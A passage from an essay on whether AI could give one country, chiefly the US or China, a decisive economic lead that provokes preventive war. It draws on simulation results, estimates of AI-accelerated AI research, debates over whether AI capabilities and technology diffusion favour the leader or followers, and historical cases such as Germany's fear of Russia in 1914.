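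In the flywheel case, the gap widens whether or not hardware is scarce, though scarcity slows it a great deal. The stable gap holds steady only because hardware is scarce. With enough chips, it would widen about as fast as the flywheel gap does when chips are scarce. Even a narrowing gap narrows over decades, and a government that is behind may see little difference between a gap that takes 32 years to halve and a permanent one.

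A fairly small increase in μ, to above about 0.064, would also make the stable gap start to widen if its other numbers stayed the same. Sytsma chose the range of μ to match annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP, so on his scale the leader would have to raise its spending from 5 percent of GDP to about 6.5. Even 5 percent is very high. He estimates that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was running at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of world GDP. If the leader invested at that rate, even the flywheel's lead would close whenever hardware was scarce, since it needs a μ of about 0.036 to keep growing. A leading AI power would presumably spend more than the world average, but the hardware route still requires enormous, sustained investment.

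### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random. He ran the model 500 times for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of investment, for a total of 4,000 runs, each of which simulated 20 years.

About 21 percent of the runs converged. Another 28 percent diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap in income, and in these the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The remaining 51 percent, or 2,024 runs, reached a hundredfold gap. To get there from parity, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire annual income.

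A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common. It occurred in 39 percent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment. The share of runs that converged stayed between 20 and 24 percent, so a longer head start mostly made divergence worse without making it more likely.

Research was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs, or 96 percent. That share is high partly because Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should have been positive in five-eighths of all runs, or about 2,500. About 78 percent of those runs (1,942 of 2,500) produced a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5.5 percent of the rest (82 of 1,500).

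A lead always widens when λx is positive, so the roughly 844 converging runs must all have had a negative λx. Without self-reinforcing research, about 56 percent of leads closed, 38 percent widened without becoming extreme, and about one in 18 became a hundredfold gap. Scarce hardware accounts for much of this convergence. If chips never ran short, the first condition alone would determine whether a lead closed, and only about 14 percent of these draws would converge.

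Of the 82 extreme runs without self-reinforcing research, 80 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two depended on learning and deployment alone, because a leader whose deployment grows quickly soon runs short of hardware.

The headline figure of about half therefore doesn't estimate how likely such dominance is. Using the same results, someone who gave self-reinforcing research a one in ten chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent. The 78 percent would also be lower if the range for λx included values only slightly above zero.

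These numbers are more reassuring than the headline result for the competition that *Superintelligence Strategy* would permit, because in the model, growth without self-improvement rarely leads to a hundredfold gap. But a far smaller gap would be enough to upset a military balance. In Fearon's model of the commitment problem, a shift of a few percentage points in the odds of victory can be enough.

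### AI that speeds up AI research

The distinction between self-improvement and ordinary growth is also not sharp. Hendrycks and Khoja would place the boundary at the intelligence recursion, which happens without human researchers. In Sytsma's model, the feedback begins as soon as a better AI helps its owner increase its lead, no matter how many people are still involved.

Some of that help has already arrived. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, from the inside. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95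 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change, and it attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI.

People were still heavily involved. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at the company described early signs that it might soon. A country could double its pace of progress this way without crossing the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

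Researchers themselves have probably sped up by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a doubling in the overall rate of progress. Because progress also comes from more computing power, that doubling requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises her rough guess for today to about ten times. Engineers at Anthropic were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

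These findings bear on λx, the most influential parameter in the simulations. Sytsma set its upper limit by assuming that automation makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, which adds three times the normal rate of about 1.4 a year. He treats half of software progress as relevant to the wider economy and assumes that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. Speed-ups of two and three times, the range Cotra uses for algorithms, would give about 0.17 and 0.35. Either value would put the leader well inside the group in which 78 percent of runs ended in extreme dominance.

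One reason for caution about that step is that the formula gives the yearly increase in the logarithmic gap, but the model uses it as a growth rate per unit of gap. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model understates the effect below that ratio and increasingly overstates it as the ratio rises above 2.7.

λx depends on the difference between the blocs, but METR measured a single company. If Chinese laboratories get a similar boost from their own AI, or from stolen or openly published models, the gap need not be self-reinforcing. The follower could still fall further behind in capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes a capability gap, the difference between two countries' AI at one moment, from a calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If both sides' progress doubles in speed and the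 follower stays six months behind, the capability gap doubles too.

### What the follower can do, and how soon

Sytsma also asks whether a follower could stop the leader from pulling further ahead. He reran every run that reached a hundredfold gap, starting from the moment the leader first became five times as rich, with one of two policies in place.

"Full-stack denial" means cutting the leader off from advanced chips and hampering its efforts to build more data centers. At medium strength, it lowers β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware bottleneck, and makes the technology and hardware gaps close somewhat faster. "Ecosystem containment" means using technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, so that the leader earns and learns less from it. The table shows the share of extreme runs in which each policy kept the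 gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years.

| Policy | With self-reinforcing research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

The flywheel shows why denial works so well when research is not self-reinforcing. Strong denial changes the flywheel's condition for scarce hardware from 0.09 > 0.02 to 0.044 > 0.042. The lead still grows, but the gap would take more than a century to double instead of 4.5 years.

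Where research reinforces itself, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average in the runs where it failed to prevent the gap. This is partly because the strongest policy is weak. It lowers λx by 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.5, so research keeps reinforcing itself in most of these runs. A follower that could do more damage would get better results.

Strong denial prevents about 25 percent of the self-reinforcing cases if the follower starts early, roughly double the figure for a start at the fivefold gap. A shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, concludes that weak early measures beat strong late ones. That seems too general. Without self-reinforcing research, strength appears to matter at least as much as timing, since strong denial does nearly as well late as early, while weak denial at the fivefold gap fails in 70 percent of cases.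 The figures for the self-reinforcing cases also rest on only about 80 runs.

A closing window could lead to war because it gives the follower a reason to act while action can still work, just as the commitment problem gives a declining state a reason to act early. The policies in the model are peaceful, and they fail most often in the cases a follower would fear most. A government that came to believe export controls and trade barriers could not stop a rival might turn to sabotage or war, which are outside shocks of the kind that the definition of decisive economic advantage leaves aside.

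Destroying data centers in a single attack would shrink the gap only temporarily, because the leader would keep learning and reinvesting as before. In the flywheel scenario, an attack that halved every gap would set the leader back about four and a half years if hardware were scarce, and one year if it were plentiful. For a lasting effect, the follower would have to keep attacking or do something drastic enough to change how the leader's economy works, and either would look much more like a war than a single raid would.

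A follower that acts early also has to act on poor information. In Sytsma's scenarios, all leads follow the same path during the head start, whether they later explode or fade away. The follower loses some leverage if it waits until it can tell them apart, but if it acts sooner it may attack over a lead that would have closed by itself. Signs of self-reinforcing research are especially hard to read from outside. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Even well-informed observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

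Sytsma suggests that governments prepare for this by watching how fast rivals deploy and reinvest, and by having options ready. He does not recommend any particular policy to any country. This is sensible advice for one government, but if two rivals both followed it, each would see the other preparing to cut off its growth at short notice, and each would have less time to find out what the other intended.

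It is also unclear whether a follower could carry out full-stack denial. The United States, the likelier leader of the two, restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. A follower usually has less control over the supply chain than the leader does, which makes the peaceful options weaker than they appear in the table and the violent ones relatively more tempting.

### Where the assumptions matter

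The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so a country can always replace a missing worker with more AI. In an appendix, Sytsma tests this assumption by making the two imperfect substitutes, and finds that lasting dominance remains possible but may arrive at a different speed. Imperfect substitution can make additional AI add either more or less to the total supply of labor. Suppose AI and people are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2. When AI does a quarter as much work as people, 10 percent more AI adds about 3.3 percent to the labor supply, compared with 2 percent under perfect substitution. When AI does nine times as much work as people, the same increase adds 7.5 percent instead of 9 percent.

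The appendix concentrates on cases like these, in which AI can take over most of what people do. If some essential tasks needed people no matter how good AI became, a leader could pile up hardware and gain little from it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives only a 1 percent gain from 10 percent more AI once AI does nine times as much work as people, and the gain keeps shrinking as more AI is added. This limit may be the best economic reason to doubt the extreme results.

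The equations also put no limit on how large a lead can grow. With λx at its highest value of 0.5, that term alone would turn a 28 percent technology lead into a hundredfold lead in less than six years. After ten years the leader's technology would be more than a quadrillion times as good, which is not a meaningful figure. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a runaway gap would level off at a very large but finite size. The model is therefore more informative about whether a lead starts to grow than about how large it becomes.

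The results also depend on the choice to draw each number independently and uniformly. Sytsma let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because, he says, they have no empirical precedent. In real economies, the values might be linked. For example, a country whose technology leaks quickly might also lose its lead in deployment quickly, and independent draws miss such patterns.

Sytsma's model treats copying only implicitly and leaves out trade and alliances. A positive λx means that the leader's self-improvement outweighs the copying, whereas in *Agreements Have a Clock*, diffusion closes a fixed share of the follower's capability gap every month. If the leader sold the follower cheap AI-made products, both would become richer, but the follower might have less reason to build its own AI industry. A follower with rich allies could also pool hardware with them.

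The country with the best AI today may not be the one that ends up leading. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, finds that the United States keeps a steady lead in output as long as AI mainly helps people work. When AI can produce on its own, the number of AI agents matters more, and China's output has a good chance of catching up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* likewise points out that China could gain an advantage without the best models because it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a huge scale. Either country could then have reason to fear falling behind.

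The equations compare income per person, which is a poor measure of military strength. Military strength depends on the size of the whole economy and on how much of it a government can mobilize. At market exchange rates, income per person in the United States is already more than five times China's, but China's economy is still well over half the size of America's.

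## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce more than all other countries combined, and eventually more than 99 percent of total output. He tentatively concludes that the leader, whether the United States or China, probably could, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

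Davidson thinks a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world, "without acting aggressively towards other countries and without breaking any international norms". It would build factories, guard its inventions and choose its trading partners, as states do now. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. Rivals would have no superintelligence project to sabotage, but in Fearon's model they could still have a reason to fight early.

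### Growth that speeds up with size

Ordinary growth does not let one country outgrow the rest of the world. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same steady rate, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson argues that AGI, by which he means the automation of both mental and physical work, would make economic growth accelerate. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI it could use that output to build chips and robots that do the work, then use what they produce to build still more. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

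His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's output today, t is the time in years and k is the same for every country. An economy that follows it grows at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two economies that do not trade, with outputs of 3 and 2, and set k at 0.02. They start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. The larger is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at first, 2.25 times after ten years, 6 times after 15 and 13.5 times after 16. Its output becomes infinite before the seventeenth year ends, so no real economy could follow the equation for long. Davidson needs it to hold only until one country is far ahead, which he thinks would take growth fast enough to double output every couple of years.

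Countries that trade heavily with each other grow more like a single economy, so the bigger trading bloc pulls ahead, whatever the size of its members. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded together, it would outgrow the United States. A leading country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by itself. Davidson thinks AI could raise a country's share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would put the American share at 73 percent. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if the technology required a huge industrial buildout. The United States and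 its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

The leading country's rise from a quarter to half of world output might be the part that frightens a rival, and it would happen before the leader was big enough to outgrow the rest of the world.

No country makes everything it needs, either. American chip production depends on ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, and rebuilding its knowledge from scratch would be very expensive. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere by two thirds. He thinks a leading country might accept this because very fast growth would soon make up the loss, or might use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms. An economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, but one growing at 30 percent a year would need a little over four years, which is a long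 time for an elected government to ask voters to wait. Gradual separation, which Davidson finds more plausible than a sudden break, would avoid the fall but give rivals years of warning.

Members of a bloc might also worry that they could be shut out later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this would deter a bloc whose members shared an ideology, and a single country could use its government to stop any part of its economy from splitting off. But smaller American allies would have some reason to worry that they might be excluded next, once the authoritarian countries had fallen behind.

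Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody controls yet, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would dominate economically. If countries took shares in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the energy. Its lead would not widen, but it would become permanent, because the others could no longer catch up once technology reached its limits. The lead would widen only if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

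The claim about norms looks weakest here. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of outer space. States disagree about what this means for the resources there, but rivals would be very unlikely to see one country taking over the whole solar system as ordinary economic activity. Such a takeover is also a distant prospect for AI short of superintelligence.

### How a delay becomes a gap

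When growth speeds up, a country that stays the same length of time behind the leader falls further behind in output, as it would in AI capabilities. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares this to the Tour de France, where riders thirty seconds apart are separated by more road on a descent because they are all moving faster.

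Suppose that two economies are identical except that one is always where the other was some time ago. This is how far ahead the leader would be:

| Annual growth | Follower three months late | Two years late | Ten years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7% ahead | 6% ahead | 34% ahead |
| 18% | 4% ahead | 39% ahead | 5 times as large |
| 30% | 7% ahead | 69% ahead | 14 times as large |
| 100% (output doubles yearly) | 19% ahead | 4 times as large | 1,024 times as large |

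The gap also opens quickly. If one country starts 6 percent ahead and its growth jumps from 3 to 30 percent two years before the other's does, its lead reaches 69 percent in those two years and then stays there. The follower loses ground at the start of the boom, when it has the least evidence about how long the boom will last or whether it will join in. A government that extrapolated from those two years would expect to keep falling further behind.

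Coefficient Giving builds the delay into a standard model of automation. The economy consists of many tasks, each of which either people or machines do, and total output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f),

where K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. The higher f is, the faster the economy can grow, because it can use its output to build more machines but not to make more people. In the central case, f rises along an S-shaped curve for 15 years until machines do everything, at which point the leading economies grow by 18 percent a year. Other countries follow the same curve after a delay.

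The length of the delay depends on costs, because firms automate a task once a machine is cheaper than a worker. If machine costs halve every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to wages as in another will automate about ten years later, since a tenfold fall in costs takes about 3.3 halvings.

A ten-year delay leaves the follower's income after 25 years at about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. By then both economies have automated fully, but the leader has had ten extra years of 18 percent growth while the follower has had ten extra years at the old rate. If the old rate was 2 percent and growth is continuous, the ratio of their incomes is e^(10 × (0.18 − 0.02)), or about 5. The shape of the transition between the two growth rates does not affect the final gap.

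Whether the fivefold gap lasts depends on growth after the transition. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap becomes permanent. If the boom fades, the leader slows first and the follower closes the gap. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening, as in Davidson's first argument. Followers could also grow faster than the leader by copying it. Coefficient Giving hopes this will happen but does not want to count on it.

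The essay is about poor countries and counts China among the leaders, so its fivefold gap does not predict American dominance over China. The reasons it gives for delay still help in comparing the two countries. Employers have less to gain from automation where wages are low, and Chinese wages are well below American ones. Machines also need reliable electricity, capable managers and factories, all of which China has. A Chinese car plant that already runs on robots can easily add a better one. China's delay should therefore be much shorter than Mali's, except where it runs short of chips.

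### Whether copying speeds up too

Davidson regards the spread of technology as the best objection to his own argument. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because copying is easier than inventing. AI companies reveal a lot even when they try not to. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, included a graph of performance against computing power that helped others build similar systems. Selling access to a model also lets customers train their own models on its answers.

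Trade would spread the gains further. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems show German workers how to convert German factories to build robots. If several American companies competed for the contract, German firms might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, and each generation would build the next one there.

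To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making sales that raised American GDP. Davidson thinks it might try in two situations. A small group might seize power at home and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. Or the United States and its allies might extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, which he considers the most likely route.

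Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that the leader would hardly need to try, because spying, leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If a country's technology were advancing 100 times as fast as normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop once AI systems did the sensitive work, because there would be no employees to recruit as spies.

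Davidson answered that the engineers doing the copying would have AI too. He saw no reason why AI should speed up copying less than inventing, since copying starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might become almost 100 times as fast if Germany, France and Brazil had comparable AI workforces. But he was imagining one country deep in an intelligence explosion and everyone else months behind. Based on his own forecast, a project six months behind might do research at about a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson accepted that German copying could plausibly be too slow with such a gap, although Germany might still catch up if AI progress leveled off while industry had years of expansion left.

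Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the follower's delay would shrink about as fast as the leader's growth rises, and the follower's position depends on this. In the table, if growth rises from 3 to 30 percent and the delay shrinks from two years to ten weeks, the leader is still only about 5 percent ahead. If the delay stays at two years, the leader is 69 percent ahead. Kokotajlo's reply is strongest when the leader already has superintelligence. When both sides have AI that is roughly as good as a skilled person, Davidson seems to have the better argument about designs and software.

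Building factories is harder to speed up. A country can copy a robot's blueprint in an afternoon and still need years to build the plants, power lines and mines to make it in large numbers. This means a follower takes longer to catch up, but it also slows the leader. Davidson guesses that after AGI the world's physical capital would double about once a year. In an appendix, he imagines an AI company with $1 trillion of capital trying to overtake the world's roughly $400 trillion in nine months. The company would have to double its capital every month, and he would bet against that happening immediately after AGI. At one doubling a year, it would need nearly nine years, even if everyone else's capital didn't grow.

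Growth may also stop well short of these rates. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument becomes much less important if robots cannot do most physical work, because poorer countries could then specialize in making things. In that case, AI that automated office work would probably help the United States first, because banking, law and software make up a large part of its economy. But once AI made office work cheap, physical production would be the scarce part of the economy, which would favor China because it has more factories.

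### Growth and the model gap at the end of 2026

So far the American economy shows little sign of outgrowing the rest of the world. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data-center boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. Spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, which is 1.3 percentage points above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, which add to production in other countries. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

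Other economists agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had small effects on productivity, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes gains from working existing people and machines harder. That measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

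These figures are a weak guide to the next ten years because companies are still building most of the capacity. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection that spending on the buildout will average 3.63 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. By coincidence, that is almost exactly the investment rate at which a lead stops shrinking in the flywheel scenario of RAND's model when hardware is scarce.

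The gap between American and Chinese models is also short. For models that anyone can download, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, a month after its weights came out, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. This number goes up by one every day until somebody releases a better open model, so lags at release are easier to compare. They were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the Chinese lag has, if anything, been shrinking. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model launched in second place overall on a different index, behind Claude Opus 5.5.

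If three months were the whole delay, the leader's economy would be less than 1 percent ahead at today's growth rates and 7 percent ahead at 30 percent growth. Neither lead looks like a reason for war. But Raschka points out that American laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the actual delay may be longer.

For growth, too, the delay that matters is in using AI across the economy, and a shortage of chips could stretch that delay to years. In May 2025 the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, although the data behind this estimate cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and mainly want to put AI to use. If so, a shortage of chips would probably worry them more than a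 three-month lag on a benchmark.

### American dominance as Chinese officials read it

The 74 percent figure appears in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which the White House published in January 2026. Historians use "Great Divergence" for the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The report asks whether AI will cause a second one, and describes the Trump administration as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance". In April, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the Economic Report of the President, repeated the question and changed "global dominance" to "global supremacy".

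The evidence in the January report points to smaller effects than its language implies. The report excludes AGI from its analysis and does not predict whether a second divergence will happen. The studies it collects put AI's eventual effect on GDP at about 1 to 45 percent, excluding one estimate that assumes full automation. Even if the United States gained 45 percent over ten years and China gained nothing, their relative GDP would shift less than it would from a two-year delay at 30 percent growth. The Council of Economic Advisers also argues that the lowest estimates are already too low, because AI investment added 1.3 percent to GDP at an annual rate in early 2025. This argument compares construction spending with the productivity gains the studies were trying to predict, and Furman's result suggests that much of that spending goes abroad.

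The report's plan for dominance relies on exporting technology, which is nearly the opposite of what Davidson says a country must do to outgrow the rest of the world. Selling AI widely makes American companies richer and also helps their customers catch up. But the United States sells to its partners while restricting China's access to the most advanced chips, which resembles the American-led bloc that Davidson considers the most likely way for his scenario to happen.

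The United States has started asking other countries to choose between its AI coalition and China's rival framework. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters, to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft warned that joining China's framework would probably shut them out of the coalition: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that every country has the right to choose its own partners.

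Chinese officials have objected mostly to being shut out, and much less to the United States growing too fast. In July, Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the Commerce Ministry's response to accusations that Chinese companies had trained their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. The ministry called the threat of sanctions a typical form of "AI hegemony" and said that American companies distill Chinese models too. Washington sees stopping distillation as protecting property, but it is also one of the steps a leading country would have to take to keep its technology from spreading, and Beijing already treats it as hostile. A policy can therefore look aggressive to the country it targets even if it breaks no international norm.

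Chinese scholars have noticed the change in American aims. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"), argue that the logic of American AI strategy has shifted from technology to power since Trump returned to office. They call AI a core variable that defines national competitiveness and redraws the boundaries of competition between great powers, which is close to the American view. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, find that Washington now puts national security first and relies on more systematic sanctions and rebuilt alliances. But they see plenty of room for cooperation, such as on safety and keeping AI weapons from spreading.

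Some official Chinese statements are also conciliatory. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called for "a race of catching up with one another", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during Xi Jinping's visit in September and had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Diplomats make such statements whatever their leaders privately fear, so they are weak evidence of Chinese intentions.

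China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of ignoring that Chinese and American models are now released close together, and said that some Chinese models were already among the best. If the Chinese government believes this, it has little reason to start a war for fear of falling behind. It might see more reason to if American data centers and factories began to multiply much faster than Chinese ones, even if the models stayed level.

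## How states have reacted to fast-growing rivals

In July 1914 Germany's leaders accepted the risk of a European war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength, and between 1961 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without going to war, and the United States has not attacked China in more than three decades of much faster Chinese growth. Yet the rival's economy gained far more ground in these last two cases than Russia's did before 1914 or China's did in the early 1960s.

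### Three theories about rising powers

A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order has almost caught up with the leading state. A much weaker challenger expects to lose, so it will not fight. His argument, which he called power transition theory, is nearly the opposite of the older view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. *The War Ledger*, which he and Jacek Kugler published in 1980, traces major wars to the difference in growth rates between the two strongest states. By their count, about half of the cases in which one leading contender overtook another ended in war, and no contenders fought without an overtaking.

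Dale Copeland expects the declining state to attack. In a 2000 book on the origins of major wars, he argued that the aggressor usually has the strongest army but believes its decline will be steep and irreversible. Such a state is especially dangerous if its rival has more people, land and industry, because reform at home cannot then stop the decline. This argument is close to Fearon's commitment problem. Copeland added trade in a 2015 book, arguing that a state that depends on foreign markets will keep the peace as long as it expects to go on trading, but may fight if it expects others to cut it off. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, and attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after losing that supply in 1941.

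Graham Allison bases his argument on the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Allison does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable, but according to a replication study by graduate students and faculty at New York University, he inferred from the twelve wars that the likelihood was high.

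That inference depends heavily on which cases Allison included. If he overlooked eight peaceful transitions, the share ending in war would fall from 75 percent to 50, and peaceful transitions are easy to overlook because historians write less about them. The only two of his cases that began after 1945 were both peaceful, so the older wars may be a poor guide to how states with nuclear weapons behave.

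Critics also dispute how he classifies some cases. The file treats the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain. Joseph Nye objects that Germany had already passed Britain in industrial strength by 1900, and that German fear of Russia was one of the war's causes. If Nye is right, the rivalry that mattered most to Germany's leaders in July 1914 was with Russia, and Germany was the declining state in it, as Copeland's theory would predict.

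### Germany and Russia before 1914

*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) reconstructs the thinking of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, from the diary of his assistant Kurt Riezler. Bethmann had restrained Austria-Hungary during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, but after the assassination at Sarajevo he promised to support it against Serbia, whatever it decided. "The future belongs to Russia which grows and grows," he told Riezler. He expected Germany's position to become untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland.

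Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had been blunter before the assassination. In May, according to Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, he told his Austrian counterpart that waiting would reduce their chances. A few weeks later he told the German foreign secretary that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Bethmann conceded in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

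Yet the Russian economy was barely gaining on Germany's. Angus Maddison's estimates put Russian output at about 95 percent of Germany's in 1900 and 98 percent in 1913, a relative gain of 0.2 percent a year. In manufacturing, Russia was losing ground. Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world production fell from 8.8 to 8.2 percent over the same years, while Germany's rose from 13.2 to 14.8 percent. These estimates are rough, but they make a Russian economic surge unlikely.

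In the summer of 1914 Russia adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the front sooner. If the German army stayed the same size, the Russian army would grow relative to it by about 12 percent a year. German planners counted on defeating France before Russia could mobilize fully, so faster railways threatened their plan even more than extra soldiers did.

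Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany deliberately provoked the war to become a world power. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, citing Fischer and Imanuel Geiss, describe a wave of German newspaper articles warning that Russia would attack in 1917, and a December 1912 request that Bethmann launch a press campaign. If officials were spreading the fear, they did so partly to build support for a war that some of them wanted for other reasons.

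German generals had also demanded preventive wars before, without success. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* records such demands in 1875, 1887 and 1905. Germany had a far better chance in 1905 than in 1914, because Russia was losing a war against Japan and facing revolution, but it did not attack. As late as June 4, 1914, Bethmann told the Bavarian ambassador that he rejected a preventive strike because it "would topple several thrones".

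Jarausch's own account falls between these positions. Bethmann hoped for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia that would split Russia from France and Britain. He was prepared to accept a continental war because the generals promised a good chance of winning it, but he regarded a world war as an unacceptable danger. Fear of Russia made him willing to take more risk, though he would have preferred to get his way without fighting Russia. He also feared losing Austria-Hungary, Germany's only important ally, and reports of naval talks between Britain and Russia alarmed him.

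*Better Now Than Later* (Snyder 2014) finds that all the continental great powers considered 1914 a favorable moment for war. This is a harder problem for any theory of decline, because if Germany's odds were getting worse, Russia's must have been getting better, and Russia should have wanted to wait. Part of the answer may be that all the powers overrated attack. *Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera 1984) describes a growing belief in Europe that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Good Authority points out that each of the continental powers would have done better on the defensive.

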